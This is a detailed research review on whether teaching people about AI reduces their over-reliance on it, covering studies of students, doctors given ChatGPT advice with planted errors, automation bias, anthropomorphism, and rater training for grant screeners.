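In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), people used AI to answer questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how well they had done. Those who reported more technical knowledge and a more critical view of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This correlation does not show that courses cause overconfidence, but trainers have reason to check whether they do. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) argue in *Knowing About Knowing* that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

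Many of these surveys also rely on people's descriptions of their own knowledge, which the trials suggest are poor predictors of behaviour. In the French school, pupils' answers about AI barely correlated with their marks (r = 0.01) and did not reliably predict how they dealt with the chatbot. People who rated their AI literacy higher were no harder for Fan and colleagues' chatbots to persuade. If a foundation hands out a feedback form after its course, the answers will show whether the screeners liked the course but may not show whether they question the AI's reasons more.

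### Length, interactivity and practice

The trials look more consistent when they are sorted by whether blanket suspicion would have been enough to succeed.

| Trial | Teaching | Would blanket suspicion score well? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | No | No clear fall in over-reliance, more under-reliance |
| Orchinik and Rand | Warning of four sentences | Yes | Attitudes changed about half as much |
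| Fan and colleagues | Game, about 15 minutes | Yes | Odds of persuasion 42% lower |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop with practice, 2 hours | Partly | More follow-up questions, no clear rise in d' |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two videos | No | Less exact mirroring, no gain in accuracy |

Teaching had its clearest effects on the outcome that mattered in trials where refusing was always right. The gains were small or uncertain when people also had to recognise good advice or produce a better answer. Morrill and Noetel's result is the main exception, and it should be repeated in a larger trial with current models. Until then, an organisation should assume that a short lesson on how AI works will change how often its evaluators say no, but not count on it to improve their choices.

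Lesson length by itself explains little about the results. The shortest lesson had one of the clearest effects and the four-minute text may have done harm, but their tests were so different that comparing them shows almost nothing about length. None of the trials taught the same material at two different lengths. Two hours of teaching changed what teenagers did two days later, the longest delay in any of these trials. Evaluators may take a course in January and screen applications in June, and none of the trials tested whether the effects last that long.

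The case for interactivity is promising, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of interactivity from that of content. One group played a game in which they acted as a language model, while the comparison group watched a video on a different topic. A fair test would show the comparison group a video of someone else playing the game.

Practice with the task seems more likely to work than instruction alone, judging mainly by the French workshop. Pupils there made a prediction, saw what happened and tried again, whereas the Estonian pupils read about errors and had to find them unaided for the first time during the test. But the two trials differ in so many other ways that they offer only weak evidence for practice, though they do suggest what to study next. The decisive trial would compare two hours of practice with a two-hour lecture.

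Practice probably also needs feedback, since people can hardly learn which advice to believe if they never find out which of it was right. A pupil can look up the solution to a puzzle about hugs or broken scales, but a screener who overrules the model's "fail" on quality usually never hears whether she was right. If she accepts the "fail", she never sees the application again. She could screen forty applications a week for years with the model's advice and learn very little about when to believe it.

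Almost none of the trials dealt with criteria of this kind. The conversations about political attitudes involved questions with no correct answer, but participants had no case to assess. The survival rankings are the closest match because they call for judgment and have an expert standard, and training did not improve people's final decisions on them. None of these trials gave trained and untrained people the same applications, some with sound rationales and others with faulty ones, and asked which applications deserved a review.

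## Trained professionals tested with wrong advice

Doctors resemble a foundation's screeners more than school pupils do. They judge one case after another, often in a hurry, and they know things about each case that a chatbot's explanation may leave out. Several teams have given doctors AI advice that contained errors, and one team recruited only doctors who had taken a long course on AI.

### Forty-four doctors and three planted errors

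Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that every doctor had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, ten times the length of the French school workshop. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

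Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for any case and use their ordinary reference sources. The researchers randomly chose 22 doctors to get the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. The other 22 got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

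Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The marking scheme appears in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences. For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Each part was marked separately, so a doctor with the wrong diagnosis could still earn some marks.

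Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the estimated gap was 14.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. On the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

Those averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained planted errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 62% on the cases with errors, 23 points lower than the doctors given sound advice. This gap may understate the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

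### Every doctor had the training

The researchers randomised the errors, so the errors very probably caused the lower scores. Twenty hours of AI literacy training did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because no untrained doctors worked through the same cases. The trained doctors lost 12 points to the errors. If untrained doctors would have lost 24, the training halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 12, it made no difference. The team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, can't settle this either, because all 60 of its doctors had training too.

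The researchers blame automation bias for the whole fall, but their design can't establish this because the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. A hypothetical doctor might score 65% on a hard case alone and 85% with sound advice. If she gets faulty advice, recognizes the faults and ignores it, she still scores 65%, which is 20 points below the comparison group even though the advice didn't mislead her. The 62% estimated for the flawed cases may not be far below what these doctors would have scored on their own. A third group with no AI advice would have separated the harm of following bad advice from the loss of good advice.

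This matters for training because spotting a bad recommendation and knowing the right answer are different skills. A doctor might learn from a course on AI to doubt ChatGPT's diagnosis of lupus, but she won't learn from it what the patient has.

### Experience in the job

Medical knowledge should help people recognize wrong advice, but experimental results differ on how much it helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

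| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions best, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how much people defer to advice labeled as coming from an AI. A real tool might mislead them less often.

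Experienced doctors did better in a newer study, which Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and which Columbia DBMI describes in a university article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among members of the public, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu thinks experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

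Several differences could explain why the doctors in Pakistan did worse. Qazi's team wrote errors that were meant to be subtle, and graded a whole chain of reasoning instead of one answer. Their trial also admitted doctors with only provisional registration, some of whom may have had little experience. Xu's explanation seems plausible, but it is less reassuring for a foundation. At MIT Solve, people with ties to the competition were no less susceptible to written reasons than students. A screener who knows how a competition works may still know little about tuberculosis drugs in rural clinics.

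### A traffic light beside the advice

In their next trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations contained planted errors in three cases for every doctor. A random half of the doctors also saw two on-screen cues about how far to trust the advice.

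One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The other was a traffic-light rating for the particular recommendation. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three models gave 95%, 90% and 70%, the average of 85% would produce a red light.

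Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it amounts to about 15 points on those cases. That is a useful gain for a change that required no extra teaching. But the researchers report a single score for sound and flawed advice combined, so a drop in over-reliance could be hiding some under-reliance, such as doctors rejecting a correct diagnosis because they saw an orange light beside it.

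Participants also saw the two cues together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure had any effect. The traffic light seems more likely to have mattered, because it differed from case to case.

A bigger doubt is that the researchers planted the errors in the advice, so a model reading it afresh had a fair chance of detecting something odd. When a model makes its own mistake, other models often share it, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with AI judges. In that case, the light could easily turn green beside a wrong answer. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was also the model behind the recommendations. Somebody should repeat the trial with mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

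A foundation would find it harder to build such a signal because it has no accuracy figure to display for "good enough to deserve a review". It could show how often the model agreed with a panel's past decisions, as long as nobody mistook agreement for accuracy.

### Practice with a machine that fails

Well before chatbots, psychologists in Berlin tested whether people check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke and offered a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs. They could go wrong by missing a fault because the aid stayed silent, or by following a false diagnosis.

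In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) warned all 24 students that a diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with an aid that missed faults.

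Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch false diagnoses. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students practiced with false diagnoses instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm. In both experiments, students learned to distrust the particular function that had failed during training.

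Each group had about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough, though the two experiments support each other. A foundation could have the same problem. A screener who practises only on faulty "fails" may learn to check criticism closely but keep accepting faulty "passes", which give her no complaint to investigate.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used the same kind of simulation with 88 students. They trained everyone to find faults without the aid, tested them, and again warned them to check its diagnoses. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then got either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the students who had seen the early error, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

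The early failure affected how students checked the aid for longer than it affected their trust in it. Their trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking more thoroughly. Over two hours, they looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure, and they took no longer to decide. An organisation that measures only whether its staff trust the AI could therefore miss a change in how they check it.

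This seems to conflict with the emissions study, where three wrong AI figures at the start did not make workers warier of later ones. Feedback probably explains the difference. In the simulation, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students learned that the aid's advice was wrong, but the emissions workers got no such signal.

Eleven students in the 2010 experiment followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three, for example, remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". This is another reason to be wary of the mouse clicks that Lane and colleagues counted at MIT Solve, since a screener can open the budget without taking it in.

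Dietrich Manzey, who worked on both experiments, and Raja Parasuraman concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that people monitor automation less well when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. The Berlin results don't contradict the review if "prevented" means eliminated. Two of the 44 students who had met an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. A reduction of that size would be valuable in a foundation.

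The comparison also suggests that a verbal warning is a poor substitute for experiencing a failure, because all the students who did badly had been warned. The warning may still have helped, since there was no unwarned group for comparison. However, the Berlin researchers did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. In their simulation, a proper check established whether a diagnosis was correct, so extra checking carried little risk of under-reliance. But a screener who checks a judgment about quality more thoroughly may only find more reasons to reject a verdict she dislikes.

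### Judging before seeing the verdict

Several MIT Solve screeners wanted to form their own view before seeing GPT-4's, and Xu's study gives some support for doing so. Both doctors and members of the public deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, and doctors deferred especially strongly when it came with an explanation. The doctors' resilience therefore depended partly on having thought about the case themselves. But Columbia DBMI gives no figures for how much the order mattered, and people who judge first may also ignore correct advice more often.

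People can commit to an answer and still abandon it for a worse one. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted images before and after seeing AI feedback (a yes-or-no decision and a map of the suspicious areas). Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by about as much, 13.0 points, but fell by twice as much, 9.6 points.

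Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, designed a lesson in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, then consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Students who started with the weakest answers improved most, but they also had the most room to improve, and a second look at the case might have helped some of them without any AI.

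Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, because students whose answers got worse and students whose answers got better both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. This is weak evidence, since a student who changed her answer because of the chatbot should say that it influenced her, whether or not the change was wise. It would have been more revealing to ask whether she thought the change was an improvement. Every student heard the lecture, so we also can't tell what it added. The exercise does give each student a record of her own opinion before the AI could influence it, which screeners at MIT Solve never had.

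Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered alone before seeing GPT-4o's advice. Those with no other safeguard still often adopted wrong advice and rejected good advice.

### Reminders, missing answers and written reasons

Bo and colleagues therefore tested their reminder to verify on people who had already thought about the question, and it worked in only some cases. It might do less for a screener who reads the AI's verdict first. The researchers also doubt that a fixed reminder keeps its effect, because people learn to ignore warnings that appear every time. Their participants saw advice on only four questions, whereas a screener would see the reminder forty times in a week.

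The reminder had one more benefit on the logic questions. Across all the groups, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. But among people who saw the reminder and followed GPT-4o, confidence rose less when its advice was wrong than when it was right. Some of them may have suspected a problem with the advice even though they followed it.

Bo and colleagues also tested having people work out the recommendation themselves. GPT-4o argued for an answer to the logic question without naming it, or gave the steps for estimating the number of beans in a jar without the final sum. The table includes only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the beans, "good" advice was closer to the truth than the person's own guess, and any move towards the advice counts as using it.

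| Task and form of advice | Good advice used | Bad advice used | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, answer stated | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Logic, answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |
| Beans, answer stated | 91% | 85% | 0.30 |
| Beans, answer left out | 67% | 57% | 0.26 |

In the logic task, leaving out the answer mostly reduced the use of bad advice, so people may have become better at telling good advice from bad. They also used less good advice, but that drop could be due to chance. But in the bean task, people used much less of both kinds, and their ability to tell them apart hardly changed. They apparently didn't think the calculation was worth doing. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who were given the answer.

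Organisations often ask for written reasons instead. The marking scheme in the Pakistani trials effectively did this by requiring doctors to list findings for and against their diagnoses. Planted errors still lowered their scores in the 2025 trial, but it had no group that wrote no reasons, so it can't show whether the writing helped. One weakness of asking for written reasons is that a screener can copy the AI's rationale, such as "the plan for growth is vague", into the box without opening the plan.

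Having to type corrections made the emissions workers reject fewer figures. If a foundation required reasons only for accepting a "fail", screeners would probably overrule more verdicts, both sound and faulty, to avoid typing. Asking screeners for one sentence whether they accept or overrule the verdict, with a fact from the application that the AI's rationale does not mention, would at least keep the effort equal.

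## Experiments on treating the model as a person

Lane and colleagues hope that training will discourage evaluators from anthropomorphising the model. This will reduce deference only if four things are true: evaluators credit the model with human thinking, this belief makes them defer to its reasons, a course can change the belief, and deference falls once the belief has gone. Nobody has tested all four together on evaluators. Experiments with students and online volunteers have tested some of them, and the evidence is stronger for the earlier ones than for the later ones.

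### What people think a language model can do

Most people don't think of ChatGPT as a person. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacities from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for traits related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, but 12 for traits related to experience, such as happiness and fear. On a separate question about consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible score.

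Beliefs of this kind can form quickly. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers raised people's ratings of its mental capacities, and a screener might read three rationales early in the workday.

A high rating isn't necessarily a mistake, though. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar survey, and its list of thinking capacities includes "doing computations" and "remembering things". Someone can rate a computer program highly on computation without mistaking it for a human.

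These surveys also don't measure the belief that matters most in screening, which is that the model assessed the application before writing its rationale. An evaluator could give ChatGPT the lowest score for happiness and still read its rationale as she would read a colleague's. The experiments below therefore test a habit similar to the one that worries Lane and colleagues, and a course aimed at that exact habit might do better or worse than the results suggest.

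### Beliefs about the model and willingness to follow it

Some older research links seeing a machine as human with trusting it. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had features such as a name, gender and voice, even though these features didn't improve the cars' driving. In another study, people kept trusting human-like agents for longer after seeing them make mistakes. But a name and a voice can change several beliefs at once, including how capable the machine seems, and the rationales that screeners read usually come with neither.

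Colombatto and colleagues tried to separate these beliefs. Their participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers. When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

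People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. Among those who credited it with little experience, an intelligence rating 10 points higher was associated with about 3 percentage points more switching. People who credited it with feelings switched slightly less, and there was strong evidence against the idea that people who think it is conscious take more of its advice. Frequent users of companion chatbots such as Replika were more likely to call ChatGPT conscious but took its advice less often.

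People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they didn't act on that trust. A questionnaire alone would have made seeing ChatGPT as conscious look like a cause of deference.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that attributions of intelligence "enhanced trust", but they did not manipulate participants' beliefs about ChatGPT. People who have found ChatGPT reliable may call it intelligent and follow its advice without one causing the other. The questions also had right answers, and the advice came without reasons.

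Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied the chatbot's behavior instead. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half the participants, the researchers prompted the chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied two kinds of empathy: working out what the user feels and seeming to share the feeling. Participants rated the chatbot on a seven-point scale after every two exchanges. The table shows the effect of going from the lowest level to the highest.

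| What the researchers varied | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No clear change | +2.3 |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Working out the user's feelings | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Seeming to share the user's feelings | +0.5 | No clear change |

The chatbot's competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no clear effect on how human it seemed, so trust can rise substantially without people anthropomorphising the chatbot more. Warmth increased both trust and how human the chatbot seemed. This could mean that seeming human has a small effect on trust, but a friendly tone could also have increased each separately.

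About 2.0 of the 2.3 points came from the difference between low and medium competence, so the result partly reflects the unsurprising fact that people distrust a chatbot that is plainly bad at its job. Participants also only rated their trust on a scale and did not have to accept or reject a recommendation.

Kadambi and colleagues also randomly assigned each person a topic. People who discussed relationships or healthy living found the chatbot more human than people who discussed biology or American history did, by 0.7 to 0.8 points, but they trusted it no more. This is consistent with the MIT Solve screeners seeing GPT-4 as more human on subjective criteria, perhaps because they associate judgment with people, but it doesn't support the idea that they deferred to GPT-4 more because it seemed human. Still, asking for relationship advice is very different from screening a health project.

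### A video that made the model seem more human

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether the belief causes deference, because they changed the belief themselves. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video.

The "machine" video explained how a language model predicts the next word and picks among the likely ones. The "tool" video described uses for language models and gave tips on writing prompts. The "companion" video showed the model as a robot, and its narrator compared talking to it with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". Afterwards, everyone rated 40 mental capacities from 1 to 7.

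The companion video raised ratings of language models' thinking capacities to 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the other groups, and of their emotional capacities to 2.2, compared with 1.6. It didn't change ratings of bodily capacities. People who watched it found the models more human-like than the other groups did, but said they trusted the models' output less than people who watched the tool video did (4.3 compared with 4.8).

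In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample of 604 people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI from Kim and colleagues' study. Theta explained every answer and was right half the time. The companion video again made people credit language models with more mental capacities, but it did not clearly change how often they agreed with Theta.

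| Video | Agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

This doesn't rule out a small effect. Across all participants, each extra point in the rating of thinking capacities went with about 3 percentage points more agreement, while ratings of emotional capacities did not clearly predict agreement. The companion video raised belief in thinking capacities by about half a point. If that belief caused all of the difference in agreement, the video should have raised agreement by about 1.5 percentage points, which is far too little to detect with 604 people. But an effect that small would explain very little of the 12-point drop that rationales added on subjective fails at MIT Solve.

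People more likely defer to the model because they believe it is good at the job, just as they follow a satnav without supposing that it has a mind. Or they may want to save effort. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI on reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice made people less accurate than they were with no AI, and consulting the AI made them more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but they did not test whether it was related to seeing the AI as human.

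### Trying to change the belief

The machine video explains the process behind the text in mechanical terms, which is close to what Lane and colleagues seem to want. It did not lower people's ratings of the model's mental capacities. Ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale and couldn't fall much, but ratings of thinking capacities had plenty of room to fall.

The video did change other attitudes. Its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (5.0 against 4.5) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.2 against 4.7). Showing evaluators how a model works to make them warier may instead make them less wary.

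More teaching may not solve the problem. Freire and colleagues cite a study of week-long programming workshops, after which students saw Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as more intelligent and felt closer to it, but did not find it significantly less human-like. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, cites a review in which people ascribed beliefs and intentions to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. So evaluators could correctly answer in a quiz at the end of a course that the model has no opinions, then go back to reading its rationales as somebody's opinions.

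Using a faulty model may change how people see language models more than hearing about one does. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants rated language models before using Theta, and others rated them afterward. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave lower ratings for thinking capacities (5.4 against 5.8). The same was true among people who had watched the tool video (4.8 against 5.3). The difference wasn't clear across all four groups together, so this is only weak evidence.

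Colombatto and colleagues found no such drop when people took advice before rating ChatGPT. A difference in design could explain this. Their participants saw only a choice of country, without an explanation, and never learned whether it was right, while half of Theta's explanations contained a contradiction that a reader could notice.

Another idea is to show people the model doing something that no human adviser would do. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, GPT-4's answers to a question in three forms: a single answer, ten answers at once, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. They hoped that seeing the variation would make people trust the model more appropriately and anthropomorphise it less. Ratings of trust and human-likeness did not differ significantly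 between the three forms. However, a study of 19 people could have detected only a large effect, and these participants already tended not to anthropomorphise much.

The interviews suggest the method could backfire. One participant dismissed the answers as "word salad", but another thought the variation made GPT-4 seem more human, because a person asked the same question ten times would also word each answer differently. A third saw ten answers that agreed and decided the model must be drawing on a reliable source.

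It is risky to infer that the most common answer is correct. Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens if a model produces the wrong answer more often than the right one, and one of their own questions is an example. In this puzzle, Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and the task is to say which of them has an elder brother. The answer has to be Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers on the screen began by naming Keira, so anyone who went with the majority would have got it wrong.

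### Changing the words

Trainers could also avoid phrases such as "the model thinks", but experiments so far give little reason to expect this to help much. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites two studies in which anthropomorphic or trust-related wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products, though both suggest the effect may depend on the product and the phrase. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Cohn's team in which a system that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than one that called itself "the system".

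Combining more cues does have an effect. In a study by Araujo, also described by Freire and colleagues, a chatbot with a human name, informal language and a conversational manner seemed more human than a machine-like version. But Araujo changed all of these together, so the effect of the language alone is unknown.

A better reason to watch the wording is that it can affect whom people hold responsible. According to Freire and colleagues, Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the AI and its creators. At MIT Solve, the sentence "GPT-4 failed this application" would leave out the people who wrote the prompt and chose the pass mark. An evaluator who knows about those choices can question them, whether or not she thinks the model has a mind.

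### What the machine video did change

The machine video's one effect on behaviour is the most encouraging result in this research for anyone who wants to teach evaluators how models work. Chen and colleagues had made half of Theta's explanations contradict themselves. In one, Theta's answer was that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, but the explanation included the claim that the government had completely banned diving there.

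People in all four groups agreed with contradictory answers less often than consistent ones, at 62% versus 85% overall. Those who watched the machine video agreed with 57% of contradictory answers and 87% of consistent ones. The averages for the other three groups, calculated from these figures, are about 64% and 84%.

People who had watched the machine video agreed with consistent answers at least as often as the others did, so they don't seem to have been suspicious of every answer. They were better at distinguishing consistent answers from contradictory ones, with a d' of about 0.96 compared with about 0.65 for the others.

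Being more cautious about contradictory answers was a sensible response to a bad explanation, but it didn't help people find the truth in this test, because half of those answers were correct by design. A person who rejected all of them would have avoided some mistakes and made just as many new ones. With real rationales, a contradiction may well be a sign that the verdict is unsound, and the same caution would then be more useful.

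The video didn't reduce anthropomorphising, at least as the survey measured it, so that can't explain the effect either. Perhaps people who had just learned that a model writes one word at a time were less surprised when the end of a paragraph conflicted with its beginning, and so less inclined to explain the conflict away. Chen and colleagues did not test this. A similar explanation may apply to the game in which players acted as a language model in training.

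The test came in the same sitting as the video and used factual questions with two possible answers. A screener has a harder problem when a rationale is coherent but leaves out the 400 patients. Nobody has shown that the machine video would help screeners notice such an omission.

So no one has yet tested the last step in the argument for training, which is that people defer less to the model once they stop seeing it as human. Testing it would first require finding a lesson that reliably stops people from seeing the model as human.

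### Human terms as a warning and as a shortcut

Researchers also disagree about whether evaluators should give up human terms. Freire and colleagues collect the arguments against these terms. Kambhampati's group objects to calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" and prefers "intermediate computations". They argue that the word "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate what models can do. Mills and Angell object to "hallucination" because it suggests that the model perceived the world and then stopped perceiving it accurately, when it may only have produced a false sentence.

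The case for human terms comes largely from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a complicated thing will do, and Chen and colleagues based their videos on them. A person can take the physical stance and work from the thing's mechanism, or take the design stance and ask what its makers built it to do. A person can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and goals and asking what it would sensibly do next.

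In Dennett's example, someone playing against a chess program could in principle trace every operation in the computer, but she will do much better by assuming that the program "wants" to protect its queen. The assumption is useful because it helps her predict the next move, and she doesn't have to believe that the program wants anything.

Only some ways of picturing a screening model as a person help an evaluator predict what it will do. If she thinks of it as an advocate for its own verdict, she will expect more arguments when she asks it to justify a "fail", which is what the consultants who questioned GPT-4 got. If she thinks of it as a colleague with convictions, she will wrongly expect it to refuse to argue the other side. Neither picture would help her predict that most of the rationales in her pile will be severe. To predict that, she needs to take the design stance and read the instructions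 in the prompt.

Freire and colleagues accept human terms as shorthand when it is clear what they cover. Their advice to describe capacities one at a time fits the evidence fairly well. Deference goes with the belief that the model is competent, and a screener may assume that a model competent at one task is competent at the next. For example, she may see GPT-4 summarise an application accurately and suppose that it can also judge whether the application deserves a reviewer's time.

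Telling the evaluator that the model is "only a machine" would, if it worked, reduce her trust in both its summary and its judgment. It would be more useful to tell her how well the model does each task. If, hypothetically, it found the right budget line 98 times out of 100 but agreed with the foundation's own panel about quality only 60 times, she could rely on it for the budget and judge quality herself. No experiment has compared such descriptions with a lesson against anthropomorphising. The nearest evidence comes from Cabrera and colleagues, who had success with telling people where an AI system tended to fail.

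## What research on training raters shows about subjective criteria

To judge quality herself, a screener has to know what the foundation counts as quality. Employers faced this problem long before AI, since supervisors rating staff on leadership and interviewers rating candidates on judgment have no answer sheet. Psychologists have tested ways of training such raters since the 1970s. They now favour frame-of-reference training, in which raters practise on examples and compare their scores with agreed reference scores.

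### How frame-of-reference training works

A laboratory training session takes about 45 minutes. The trainer defines the quality being rated, reads out the rating scale and describes what people typically do at each level. The raters then watch a video of someone at work and score it on their own. The trainer writes everyone's scores on a board, the group discusses why they differ, and the trainer gives the reference score and explains it.

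At the foundation, the quality might be whether an application is worth an outside reviewer's time. The trainer could explain that a 2 out of 5 describes a real problem but has no users yet, while a 4 has users and a believable way to reach more. The screener gives the text-message service a 2 because its budget is thin. The reference score is 4, because 400 patients in two districts is a lot for a service at this stage. By seeing the gap and hearing the reason for it, she learns that she gives budgets too much weight, which she would not have learned from the definition alone.

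Reference scores usually come from a few experienced raters who score each example separately and then settle their differences. Some researchers also control the examples. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) used five- to nine-minute videotapes of actors following scripts written to show realistic levels of performance. A score that matches the script is supported by more than a panel's opinion, although someone still had to decide what good performance looks like.

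### Effects on accuracy

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled earlier studies of four kinds of rater training, including frame-of-reference training and warnings about typical errors. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated that review with over four times as many studies. Both reviews support the conclusion that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, which in this research usually means closer to reference scores.

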